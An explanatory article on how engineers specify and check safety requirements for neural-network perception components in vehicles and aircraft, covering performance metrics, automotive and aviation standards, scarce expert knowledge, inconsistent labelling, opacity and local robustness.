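# Writing safety requirements for neural networks when expert knowledge is scarce and the model is an unreliable black box

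## What is a safety requirement for a neural network, and who demands one?

A safety requirement is a statement of what a system or component must or must not do to keep the risk of harm acceptable. Engineers have long written such requirements for brakes, railway signals and autopilot software, and they test each part against them before the product enters service. Manufacturers of cars, aircraft and trains now want to use neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following instructions a programmer wrote. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical parameters, often millions of them, until its outputs match the examples. A network that finds pedestrians in camera images needs safety requirements as much as the brakes do. But no engineer wrote the rules it uses to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, so it is much less clear what the requirements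 should contain and how anyone could check that the network meets them.

Regulators demand safety requirements before they approve a product, and courts may ask about them after an accident. Technical standards also call for them. Many of these standards are formally voluntary, but Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts take even purely advisory standards documents as a guide to how the profession thinks things should be. A developer usually answers all of these demands with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment.

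### From a hazard to a number

In a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, a camera supplies images, a neural network draws a box around each person it finds, and other software uses the boxes to decide whether to brake. Safety engineers begin with the hazards. The car might fail to brake and hit someone crossing the road, or it might brake hard when nobody is there and be hit from behind. The engineers use these hazards to write requirements for the whole vehicle: it shall stop short of any pedestrian in its path, and it shall not brake without cause. They then set requirements for each part. The camera must deliver a usable image, the brakes must reach a certain deceleration, and the network must find the pedestrian early enough for the other parts to stop the car in time.

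*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) traces the requirements in a similar example down to the network. The component requirement is that object detection shall identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing in their correct position when the car is 50 metres away. This requirement could apply equally to a radar, because AMLAS deliberately leaves technology and metrics out at this level. The requirements at the next level are specific to the network. Each box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole person, and it must identify the presence of any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must do this in all the lighting the car will meet and whatever the person's pose.

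"An accuracy of at least 0.93" is a key performance indicator (KPI), a quantity that engineers measure on a component, together with the value it must reach. Hawkins and colleagues explain that engineers have to translate safety into measurable quantities like this because they generally can't measure risk or safety directly on a model.

### Misses and false alarms

The counts below are invented, for a test of the pedestrian network on images that contain 1,000 people.

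| Test images | Pedestrians present | Detected | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 900 | 873 | 27 | 45 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Night | 100 | 60 | 40 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| All | 1,000 | 933 | 67 | 60 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

A miss, or false negative, is a pedestrian whom the network does not detect. A false alarm, or false positive, is a detection where there is no pedestrian. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the network detects, here 933 of 1,000, and precision is the share of its detections that are real, 933 of 993. In the car, low recall can mean injured pedestrians and low precision can mean needless braking. The network gives each box a confidence score, and a developer can trade recall against precision by choosing the score above which a box counts as a detection. With a lower threshold, the network detects more pedestrians but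 also raises more false alarms.

Someone also has to decide how well a box must fit to count as a detection. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the network's box shares with the true box divided by the total area the two cover. A box at the limit of the AMLAS example, 10% too wide and 10% too tall, has an IoU of 1/1.21, or 0.83. Researchers often compare detectors using a single figure, mean average precision (mAP). For a chosen IoU, it averages precision over the levels of recall reached as the confidence threshold changes, then averages the results over the kinds of object.

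The AMLAS requirement uses yet another measure, accuracy. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) defines it as the share of all predictions that are correct, including correct predictions that nobody is there. Suppose the area in front of the car is empty in 95 of every 100 test images. A network that never reports anyone then scores 0.95 and passes the 0.93 requirement, even though its recall is zero. Hawkins and colleagues warn developers against relying on a single measure, and their own example illustrates the risk.

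### When a KPI is valid

A KPI is valid when an engineer can learn something about safety in use from its value. In *The GAP Between AI Development and Automotive Safety Criteria*, Müller says the value must permit conclusions about how the function behaves within its planned scope of use. Engineers call that scope the operating domain or, in the standards, the operational design domain (ODD). It is a list of the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system has to work.

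The invented test above fails on this point because its images don't match the mix of conditions on the road. Its KPI, an overall recall of 0.93, was calculated correctly and may look acceptable, but nine in ten of the pedestrians in the test appeared in daylight. If half the people the car meets are out at night, recall in service is the average of 0.97 for daylight and 0.60 for night, about 0.79, and the car misses roughly three times as many people as the test suggested.

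A KPI can also be too far from the harm. In slides from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, Müller sets out a series of increasingly targeted measures, starting with mean IoU on single camera frames. The next is the number of objects that the network recognises robustly, followed by whether it recognises every vulnerable road user on a possible collision course early enough. The last is a criterion for the vehicle, such as ruling out collisions with these road users in 99.99% of cases. Mean IoU doesn't account for timing or which objects matter, so a high score is little evidence that the vehicle meets the last criterion. Müller remarks that mean IoU is popular because researchers use it in publications and competitions, while the more targeted measures are rare. Two errors that count the same in such a score may also differ greatly in danger. Hawkins and colleagues compare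 reading a 40 mph sign as 30 with reading it as 70.

### The specification that conventional methods assume

Conventional safety engineering follows the same chain, repeatedly dividing requirements into smaller ones. Under ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers define a vehicle function, develop a safety concept for it, and refine that into technical requirements until each hardware and software unit has its own. They then test each unit against its requirements, followed by the assembled parts and finally the vehicle. They draw this process as a V. Aircraft makers follow the same pattern with ARP4754A for systems and DO-178C for software, down to individual lines of code.

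All of this assumes that engineers can specify a system's behaviour explicitly, trace it from one level to the next and verify it by deterministic tests. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, describes this assumption in the aviation standards. In effect, every component is assumed to have a complete specification, which gives the correct output for every input, and a tester can check the component against it. That is reasonable for a wheel-speed sensor, but nobody has such a specification for recognising a pedestrian from pixels.

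Some familiar software checks don't work on neural networks. A reviewer can trace a line of conventional code to the requirement it serves, but a network's individual weights don't correspond to particular requirements. Software testers also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. Every neuron in a network takes some part in every calculation, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage and prove almost nothing, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note. Ladkin similarly notes that the techniques in IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard used in many industries, do not handle "black box" software, whose internal workings are hard to analyze.

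### The standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, which may be random hardware failures or design mistakes in hardware and software. However, a pedestrian detector can miss a person in fog even when its hardware and software work as intended. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers such cases. The standard's term for the cause is "functional insufficiency", meaning a shortcoming in the system's specification or performance. Müller thought neither standard was sufficient for AI, because ISO 26262 alone could not guarantee the desired level of safety and the SOTIF analyses applied only to a limited extent. But he was judging the preliminary edition of ISO 21448, and ISO has since added a document specifically for AI.

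That document is ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a step short of a full international standard.) Developers apply it together with the other two. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists its main requirements phase by phase, and none of those listed contains a number. The developer must draw up a complete and consistent set of AI safety requirements and trace each one to a vehicle-level requirement, to an assumption or critical scenario, or to a possible cause of error. The developer must also justify why the set is sufficient, and must tell the designers of the surrounding system if the network meets its requirements in only part of the input space. For the pedestrian network, the developer would have to report the recall of 0.60 at night to those designers, who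 might add a second sensor or remove night driving from the operating domain.

Mickle and Nelson give a numerical example in *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, a set of slides from a software vendor and a safety consultancy. The initial requirement is that the probability of two consecutive misses of a nearby pedestrian stay below 10⁻⁶ per hour. The input space is so complex that the developer may be unable to compute this probability, and so has to refine the requirement. The refined version has a quantitative part, no two consecutive misses in 10⁸ hours of driving, and a qualitative part, that the developer demonstrates sufficient diversity among the pedestrians. (The slide prints "108 hours", presumably because the exponent formatting was lost.) One car would need about 11,400 years to drive for 10⁸ hours, so the refined requirement is hardly easier to test on the road. Mickle and Nelson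 also don't explain where the 10⁻⁶ came from or how much diversity is sufficient.

### A cross-industry report and its successor

The general reference outside the car industry is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). This technical report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI-controlled machine, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions.

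Ladkin's first criticism is that the report is purely informative, so it obliges nobody to do anything. He then criticises its description of an AI system, in which a model holds the knowledge and an algorithm uses the model to produce, for example, a prediction. The report defines neither "model" nor "algorithm". Under this description, the algorithm is more or less ordinary software, which existing methods can often handle. Ladkin contrasts this with adaptive flight control, such as NASA's experiments with a modified F-15 fighter in which a neural network helped the pilot keep control after the loss of some control surfaces. In that system, the network is part of the controller, which sends no queries to a model and outputs directly to the actuators.

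The objection is weaker for a pedestrian detector, which does answer something like a query (who is in front of the car?) and passes the answer to other software. Ladkin also puts rather too much weight on the difference between a prediction and a command, even though the report offers prediction only as an example. His point about where the learning is located is stronger, and it leaves learned controllers outside the report's scheme. He would instead require a model that other software queries to be accurate on the queries that can lead to a hazard, and an adaptive controller to be accurate on all inputs in its operating envelope. He calls the problem of turning either requirement into a statement about risk "the big question" and does not try to answer it.

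BSI, the British standards body, still lists the 2024 ISO/IEC report as current. A technical specification in several parts, TS 22440, is intended to replace it and, unlike the report, will contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for Part 1, developers are to use these requirements together with the functional safety standards that already apply to their product. The specification is still being drafted. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, the volume of worked examples, was at the committee draft stage when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

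### Aviation

Aircraft makers need approval from an authority, and the two largest authorities take different approaches. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) as writing general guidance first, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications. EASA's central idea is "learning assurance", in which the applicant takes planned steps to show that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, so that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. The applicant must choose suitable performance metrics, test the model against them on independent data, and put quantitative bounds on how well its performance will carry over to new inputs.

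EASA describes Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, as a first set of usable objectives, not "definitive or detailed guidance". *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), by Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, proposes a method for defining the operating domain because EASA makes that definition central but offers no further guidance on it. Without a defined operating domain, an applicant cannot tell whether a KPI is valid.

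The rules are not yet final. In a September overview for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists a single formal proposal, NPA 2025-07 of 10 November 2025, which contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to bring the general framework into the rules for each branch of aviation, but the September overview does not mention a second proposal. EASA also put a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper out for comment until 12 August 2026, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems.

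Industry is also writing its own standard, ED-324 / ARP6983, through a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE. According to the committee's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and no longer change once in service. It goes no higher than design assurance level C, on a scale where A marks functions whose failure could be catastrophic. In its slides, the committee states that engineers establish the requirements at system level, and describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The thresholds therefore have to be set at a level above the standard. After a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, the committee was aiming for June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

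The FAA has a different concern, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, which is that the draft contains too much about the development process and too little about evaluating the finished model. The agency wants evidence such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and the completeness of the data. Here too the applicant defines the requirements. An early case was a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot. Collins and the FAA chose it because the risk was low, since it is rated level D and the pilot makes the decision.

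### Where the numbers come from

Two methods from the University of York come closest to a full procedure. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe SACE, which covers the whole autonomous system in eight stages. Developers define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios and specify a safe way of operating. They then develop requirements for each tier of the design, explaining at every step why the lower-level requirements preserve the intent of the higher ones. The remaining stages cover the design, hazardous failures, operation outside the defined context and verification. AMLAS applies to components that use machine learning. Its six stages run from scoping and requirements through data, training and verification to deployment, and each produces part of the safety case.

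Neither method produces the target. AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as an input from domain experts or regulations. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing it on the performance of an existing system, existing standards or stakeholders' views. The 0.93 in their pedestrian example is an illustration that they don't derive. They also acknowledge a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly intend the component to do and the explicit requirements that developers can test. To check whether a requirement closes this gap, domain experts commonly review the documents, or engineers simulate a system that only just meets the requirement and watch what happens. Shahbeigi and Hawkins, one of whom co-wrote AMLAS, concede that neither method gives detailed guidance on defining the requirements or on the criteria for assessing them.

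Hawkins's use case for ISO/PAS 8800, a network that detects stop signs, goes further. An analysis under ISO 26262 yields a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Given the number of signs the car will meet in that distance, this becomes a tolerable probability of missing any one of them. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the system's architect decides how many detections the car needs before it can respond safely. The car's speed and braking determine how far from the sign it must have them. The resulting requirement is correct detection in 95% of frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres. Hawkins gives no value for the permitted misses, the number of signs, the frame rate or the speed, so readers cannot recompute the 95% or the 80 metres.

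The requirement on false alarms is even harder to interpret. If it allows false detections in up to 1% of frames, a camera running at 30 frames a second could report a stop sign that isn't there about every three seconds. That is tolerable only if the decision software discards isolated detections.

In the last step, Hawkins combines these two requirements, and a third that each sign be placed within 1.2 metres of its true position, into one KPI, an mAP of at least 0.90. The developer has to validate that threshold. Hawkins proposes showing that any overlap poor enough to break the mAP limit also breaks the 1.2-metre limit, but that would show only that the mAP limit is no stricter than necessary. For safety, the developer needs to show the converse, that any network with an mAP of at least 0.90 also places signs within 1.2 metres and finds them in 95% of frames. The mAP alone cannot guarantee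 this because it is an average over many images.

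## Why can experts not simply write down what the network should do?

The stop sign in Hawkins's use case is unusually easy to specify. Road authorities publish its shape, colours and dimensions, so an engineer can look up what the network has to find. Nobody publishes a comparable definition of a pedestrian, and most things that perception networks have to recognise are similarly hard to define. Domain knowledge is what experts know about a task, whether or not they can put it into words or numbers. It is scarce when experts cannot state it, when nobody has it yet, or when experts state it in terms that a developer cannot use.

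### Tacit, absent and untranslated knowledge

Knowledge is tacit when people can use it but cannot state it. Almost anyone can point out the pedestrians in a street scene, but if asked for a rule, they might say "a person on foot", which excludes a wheelchair user and a toddler in a pushchair. A longer rule that includes them still has to deal with a roadworker sitting on the kerb, a shop mannequin and a life-size figure on an advertisement. A full definition would give necessary and sufficient conditions, a set of features that all pedestrians and only pedestrians have. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) cites evidence that such rules capture human categories only in part and that examples are needed as well. Even a good verbal definition would not be enough, because the network receives pixel values and nobody can say which patterns of pixels amount to a person.

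Railway experts may lack the knowledge they would need to write down. Suppose an operator wants a camera on the front of a train to report any obstacle on the track. Staff can list fallen trees, stranded cars and stray cattle, but no list would be complete. Nobody knows what else will turn up, how often, or how it will look from a kilometre away through a type of sensor the railway has never used. For a tacit concept, a developer can at least show people pictures and record their answers, but no pictures exist of obstacles that no camera has filmed. Car makers have the same difficulty. In Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues' interview study, *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, one participant said that cars "will end up in situations that no one could predict". Another said that even recordings with animals in them are hard to find.

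Experts may also have plenty of knowledge, but not in a form that developers can use. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes how machine-learning specialists worked with biochemists to build a taxonomy of proteins. The biochemists could look at a proposed grouping and object that two proteins did not belong together, or that a group was too small. These objections did not show how to set the clustering algorithm, so after each meeting the specialists adjusted its parameters, recomputed the groups and came back for another round. They eventually wrote algorithms that accepted the objections as constraints, so that people could try many groupings in one sitting. *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists* (2021) describes similar exchanges over text-processing models, where weeks or months of conversations and labelling exercises usually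 still yield nothing a developer can readily use. Better tools can help in such cases because the experts already know the answer, but they cannot extract from a railway engineer what nobody has observed.

### The missing specification as the reason for using a network

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, explain why developers cannot just wait for a complete specification. Automated driving depends on perceiving the surroundings, and perception may not be completely specifiable. This difficulty led developers to train components from examples instead of programming them. If engineers could write complete rules for recognizing pedestrians in images, they could program the rules and test the program by conventional methods. Developers chose a network because they lacked a complete specification, so a standard that requires one for a perception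 network requires what they were missing.

*Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, engineers at the testing company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch, points out that ISO 26262 assumes complete specifications. Salay and colleagues therefore recommend that the standard allow machine learning for functions that engineers cannot fully specify, and require partial specifications for them, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall. The standard can require conventional programming for the other functions.

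The argument is convincing for perception but covers less than it may seem to. Developers also choose networks because they are faster or cheaper to build than the alternative, and in those cases they have no excuse for a missing specification. Even for perception, engineers can write part of the specification. Salay and colleagues point out that they can state the requirement to identify pedestrians, trace it to a hazard, and specify what data to collect. But they cannot write the step in between, which would define which images should count as showing a pedestrian.

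Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much of ISO 26262 depends on that step. They judged which of the standard's software verification and testing methods engineers could still apply without a specification, giving highly recommended methods a weight of 2 and recommended ones a weight of 1. The score is the usable methods' share of the total weight, averaged over the standard's four levels of required rigour. It was 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing, so engineers lose about half the methods. These figures assume that engineers can still read the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, the score was 0.97 for testing and only 0.26 for verification. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for a component with neither a specification nor a readable implementation, which is the usual case for a neural network. The scores also rest on their own judgement of each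 method, and they don't measure how many faults the usable methods would find.

### The semantic gap

A written specification can exist and still fall short of what people want. This is the semantic gap between intention and specification that AMLAS acknowledges. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, draw on engineering, ethics and law to trace it to three causes:

- The environment is complex and keeps changing. New kinds of vehicle appear in cities, and people may behave differently around automated cars, so a specification that was adequate at launch can become inadequate later.
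- The system itself is complex. It has to combine several kinds of sensor, each with its own weaknesses, and its limited grasp of the scene restricts how it can react.
- People hand over decisions to it. While a human driver is available, the specification can end with an instruction to return control. Without one, it has to cover every situation, including those in which no completely safe option remains.

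In the first case, nobody yet has much of the missing knowledge, since nobody has seen next decade's traffic. When decisions pass from the driver to the car, the missing knowledge is mostly tacit. Drivers interpret a scene, make ethical judgements and decide what the law requires of them, and car makers never had to write down how to do any of this because drivers did it themselves.

Machine learning can produce a function that nobody knows how to specify. Burton and colleagues call the result a paradox with "no free lunch", because the developer no longer has to derive a specification but must demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches the intent, which still requires someone to state what the intent was.

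Some remedies reduce how much engineers need to know. A manufacturer can confine an automated car to certain stretches of motorway in good weather and forbid it to overtake, but the car then loses some of the function that customers wanted. The manufacturer can also limit the network to a narrow task and check its output against other sensors, which adds components and cost.

### Training data as an implicit specification

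Without written rules, the labelled examples define the task. If the labellers drew boxes around wheelchair users and marked them as pedestrians, the network will probably learn to classify wheelchair users as pedestrians. If the labellers left them out, it probably won't, even though nobody decided to exclude them when setting the requirements.

In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) describe the training data as an implicit specification. A reviewer cannot directly read the knowledge in a data set and disagree with it, as they could with a written traffic rule. They propose that developers validate the data as they would a specification, for example by checking that the examples used to train a driving manoeuvre contain no risky driving.

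Salay and Czarnecki do not consider a training set an adequate substitute for a specification. A specification applies to a potentially infinite number of cases, including those its writers never thought of, while a training set covers only the cases in it, which may not represent the rest. Success in training proves little, since training makes the model fit those examples. The network may pick up incidental details, such as the background behind pedestrians. Dangerous situations are often rare, so the data may contain few of them, and road conditions can drift away from those in the data.

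An experiment by Cheng and colleagues illustrates how much the data can leave undetermined. Their networks suggested movements for a car on a motorway, using 84 inputs describing the car's speed, the nearest vehicles and the road. The safety requirement was that a network should never suggest moving left at speed when another vehicle was on the left. They checked that the training data contained no such case, then trained networks of several sizes on that same data. They calculated the highest leftward speed each network could suggest with a vehicle on the left, using a mathematical analysis that covers all permitted inputs instead of a sample.

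For the five networks on which the calculation finished, the calculated speeds ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second. At the higher speed, a car would cross a lane 3.5 metres wide in less than two seconds. The middle-sized network of the five had the worst result, so size did not explain the differences in any simple way. For a sixth, larger network, the analysis could establish only that the speed would never exceed 3 metres per second. All the networks had learned from data with no bad examples, yet not all of them satisfied the requirement. One explicit sentence in a specification would have ruled the behaviour out, and Cheng and colleagues could detect it only because they had such a sentence to check the networks against.

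### Why labels do not repair the gap

Labels carry some tacit knowledge from people to the network, which is why learning from them works at all. But labellers need instructions, and whoever writes those must again put tacit knowledge into words. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) notes that comprehensive guidelines are often prohibitive to write, even for concepts that seem simple. When the guidelines are incomplete, labellers interpret the concept differently, and screening out poor workers doesn't help because careful workers disagree too.

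An engineer in the study by Habibullah and colleagues described labellers who had to mark whether each vehicle was in the same lane as the car with the camera. It was unclear what to do when that car was changing lanes, or when the road had double lane markings and only one set was valid. The engineer said such cases led to a lot of confusion among the labellers.

People also disagree with themselves. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) uses the term "concept evolution" for changes in a person's idea of a category, which can make that person's labels inconsistent. Amershi's later slides, *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (2016), report that nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times.

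This inconsistency could make a network miss a KPI. Suppose that the labels are yes or no, that a labeller's concept stays fixed, and that the labeller slips at random with the same probability *e* on every page. The two sessions agree when both labels are right or both are wrong, so (1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.817, and *e* is about 0.10. A network that reproduced the labeller's concept perfectly would then match only about 90% of the labels, so label errors alone would make it fail the accuracy requirement of 0.93 in the AMLAS pedestrian example.

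Random slips do not fully explain the changes. For six of the nine experts, changes in one direction outnumbered changes in the other by a statistically significant margin. This suggests that these experts' idea of the category had widened or narrowed between the sessions, so the network had no fixed concept to learn.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite this study, rounding the result to 81%, when they discuss pedestrian detection. A study of nine people and 200 web pages is weak evidence about labelling pedestrians, and a person standing in plain view is surely easier to label than a web page. The doubtful cases on a road are people half hidden behind a van or seen through rain at night, and these matter most for safety. An engineer whom Habibullah and colleagues interviewed selects rainy-night scenes for checking because labellers may be less accurate there than in daylight.

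A newer experiment supports the same conclusion. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 crowdworkers label 50 short texts for each of four language tasks and repeat the work two weeks later. The workers agreed with their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time, and even the most consistent worker did so only 81.5% of the time. Agreement would probably be higher for ordinary texts, because the researchers chose texts on which earlier labellers had disagreed. Developers rarely measure this consistency. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported it.

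The experiment did not support using the two kinds of disagreement to diagnose the labels. The idea was that an item is probably a matter of opinion if people differ from one another but are each consistent, and probably ambiguous or difficult if they also contradict themselves. However, two trained researchers who sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward often disagreed with each other. Their agreement ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer who collects more labels and takes the majority view will get a single answer for each image, but may not learn whether the disagreement came from carelessness or from a concept without a settled boundary.

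Kulesza and colleagues offer a partial remedy called structured labelling. A person deciding which pages are about cats can create groups within "cat" and "not cat", give them tags such as "cat poster" or "lions", and later move a whole group from one category to the other. In their tests, people labelled more consistently with this tool than with ordinary labelling, and revised their decisions more often. The tags also record some of the tacit concept, so a safety engineer could review it.

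Consistent labels can still be wrong for safety. If every labeller ignores people who are mostly hidden behind parked cars, the labels will agree, and the network will learn not to detect those people. Its recall will still look good on any test set prepared by the same labellers, because unlabelled people do not count as misses.

### What development teams report

Habibullah and colleagues interviewed 19 people from five companies, in seven groups, between December 2021 and April 2022. They recruited participants through open calls to the Swedish car industry and through their own contacts. The participants included product owners, system architects, machine-learning engineers and a safety engineer. Habibullah and colleagues coded the transcripts by theme and discussed the results in a workshop with about 20 people, many of whom had been interviewed.

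Seventeen of the 19 participants discussed how they break requirements down or why doing so is difficult. One rejected the V-model, arguing that no set of requirements could describe everything an autonomous vehicle has to do. This participant would instead start with a rough set and learn from road tests how the vehicle should behave. Another could estimate the accuracy a vehicle function needed, but not how precisely people had to label the data. The labelling precision depended on how the software worked, so developers had to translate the requirement again, and information was easily lost across so many translations. Participants also struggled to choose numerical targets. One wondered whether recognising 99% of the bounding boxes was enough. Clients sometimes sent a precise accuracy requirement with data that made it basically impossible to meet.

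Participants still used conventional methods for parts of the vehicle outside the learned components. One described dividing pedestrian detection among several sensors and algorithms, so that they were unlikely to all miss the same person and no single component had to meet an unreasonable requirement.

More recent interviews suggest that even when teams manage to write requirements, these soon go out of date. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) is based on a thematic analysis of interviews with 13 practitioners and three researchers, held between March and June 2025. Requirements debt is the accumulation of incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements, which makes a system harder to develop further. Saeeda and Abraham report that retraining changes what a network does while the document still describes the earlier version.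 A new camera or lidar has a different range and resolution, but teams update only some of the requirements that depended on the old one. When a network begins to predict where people will walk as well as where they are, engineers expect a certain accuracy and reaction time but do not write them down. Saeeda and Abraham attribute the debt mainly to AI development moving faster than requirements work, and not simply to negligence.

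Interviews like these are good evidence that engineers run into such problems, but they cannot show how often, or whether any unsafe car resulted. Some of Saeeda and Abraham's categories also rest on little evidence. They support their argument that new computing hardware makes old verification results obsolete with only one quotation, an interviewee's remark about moving "into quantum in the future". They count 13 companies, but their list of interviewees names 11. Both research teams are based in Gothenburg and drew heavily on the Swedish car industry, so the two studies are not fully independent.

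### Human drivers have no complete specification either

A developer might object that this holds networks to an unfair standard. A licensing authority tests new drivers without defining "pedestrian". It checks their eyesight and knowledge of the rules, then has an examiner watch them drive for less than an hour. If that is enough for a person, the developer might argue, a network that passes a suitable driving test should qualify too.

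The objection shows that society can accept a driver without a complete specification, and it suggests using human performance as a benchmark. But a short driving test is informative only because the examiner can assume so much about the candidate. People learn to recognise other people long before they learn to drive, so an examiner who sees a candidate stop for an adult in a raincoat can assume that the candidate would also stop for a child in a carnival costume. Seeing a network stop for the adult is much weaker evidence that it would stop for the child, because it may have learned to recognise people from different features. An equally informative test of the network would have to include the costume, and someone would have to think of including it.

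An engineer who took part in Habibullah and colleagues' study similarly said that a car has to do better than a human driver even in situations that nobody has seen before, and that humans are very good at such cases while neural networks will not be. The engineer gave this opinion in the winter of 2021–22, and neural networks have improved a great deal since then. Burton and colleagues had already noted in 2019 that networks could surpass people in classifying objects such as vehicles and pedestrians, given enough training data. But a network can have high average accuracy and still fail in unusual cases, because they contribute little to the average.

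A licence also depends on drivers being answerable for what they do and on the authority being able to take the licence away. Burton and colleagues argue that when an autonomous system causes harm, the normal conditions for blaming its manufacturer, operator or user may not be met, because none of them had enough control over the decision. A fault in a network is also present in every car that runs it, whereas a driver with a strange idea of what counts as a pedestrian endangers only the people around one car.

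## What changes when the network is opaque and easily upset?

A short driving test reveals less about a neural network than about a person, partly because a network is usually both opaque and fragile. Nobody can read the reasons for an opaque network's output from its parameters, so it is hard to find out why it fails. A network is fragile if changes that should not matter, such as a shadow or a few raindrops, can make its output worse. This makes it hard to predict where the network will fail.

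### Opacity by nature and by contract

An engineer who finds an error in a network's output cannot trace it to a faulty part. For conventional software, engineers build failure models, which describe how a fault in one component spreads until the system fails. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who work on critical machine learning, eight at five companies and two at universities. Four said they could observe only a model's inputs and outputs. One of the four, who developed and tested automated driving functions, could not tell whether an error had arisen in classification, planning or execution.

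Opacity can also hide the fact that a network is giving right answers for bad reasons. Suppose that most pedestrians in the training images are on zebra crossings, and the network comes to rely on the stripes to detect them. It will score well on test images of the same kind, so the score will not reveal the problem. A reviewer who could read the rule would reject it, because people also cross where there are no stripes. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) notes that engineers who cannot understand a network must rely mostly on black-box statistical tests.

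*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two meanings of "black box". People may not understand how a network works internally, or they may only be allowed to send it inputs and read its outputs. The driving engineer in Heyn and colleagues' study had encountered both. The engineer first said that nobody could say anything about a network's inner behaviour, but later gave a different explanation: "Why is it a black box? That's not our choice." A supplier had built the network and would not disclose the details.

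A better contract can solve only the second problem. Heyn and colleagues recommend avoiding restrictive intellectual property protection because it prevents engineers from building failure models. With access to the weights, a car maker could at least analyse the network mathematically, as Cheng and colleagues did with their motorway networks, but it still could not tell from the weights why the network produced a particular output.

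### Fragility

Engineers never test every case. If a bridge holds a 40-tonne lorry, they conclude it will hold a 30-tonne one, because they know how load affects a bridge. Nobody has a comparable rule for how changes to an image affect a network's output. Abrecht and colleagues describe a network that detected a person in a picture of a monkey after somebody pasted a guitar over the animal. In video, a network may detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next, although the scene has hardly changed.

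These errors are not random in the way that hardware failures are. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) points out that a network that no longer learns always gives the same output for the same input, right or wrong. Repeating a test on the same image therefore adds no information. Testing a slightly different image does, but passing both tests is weak evidence about the images in between unless the engineer has some reason to think the network is robust.

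### Local robustness as a requirement

Formally, a network *f* is usually called locally robust at an input *x* if *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x*′ within a distance ε of *x*. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measure distance as the largest change in any one pixel, which is a common choice. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, every pixel may become brighter or darker by up to 1% of the full range, in any combination, and the network's answer must stay the same. A program called a verifier tries to prove that it does.

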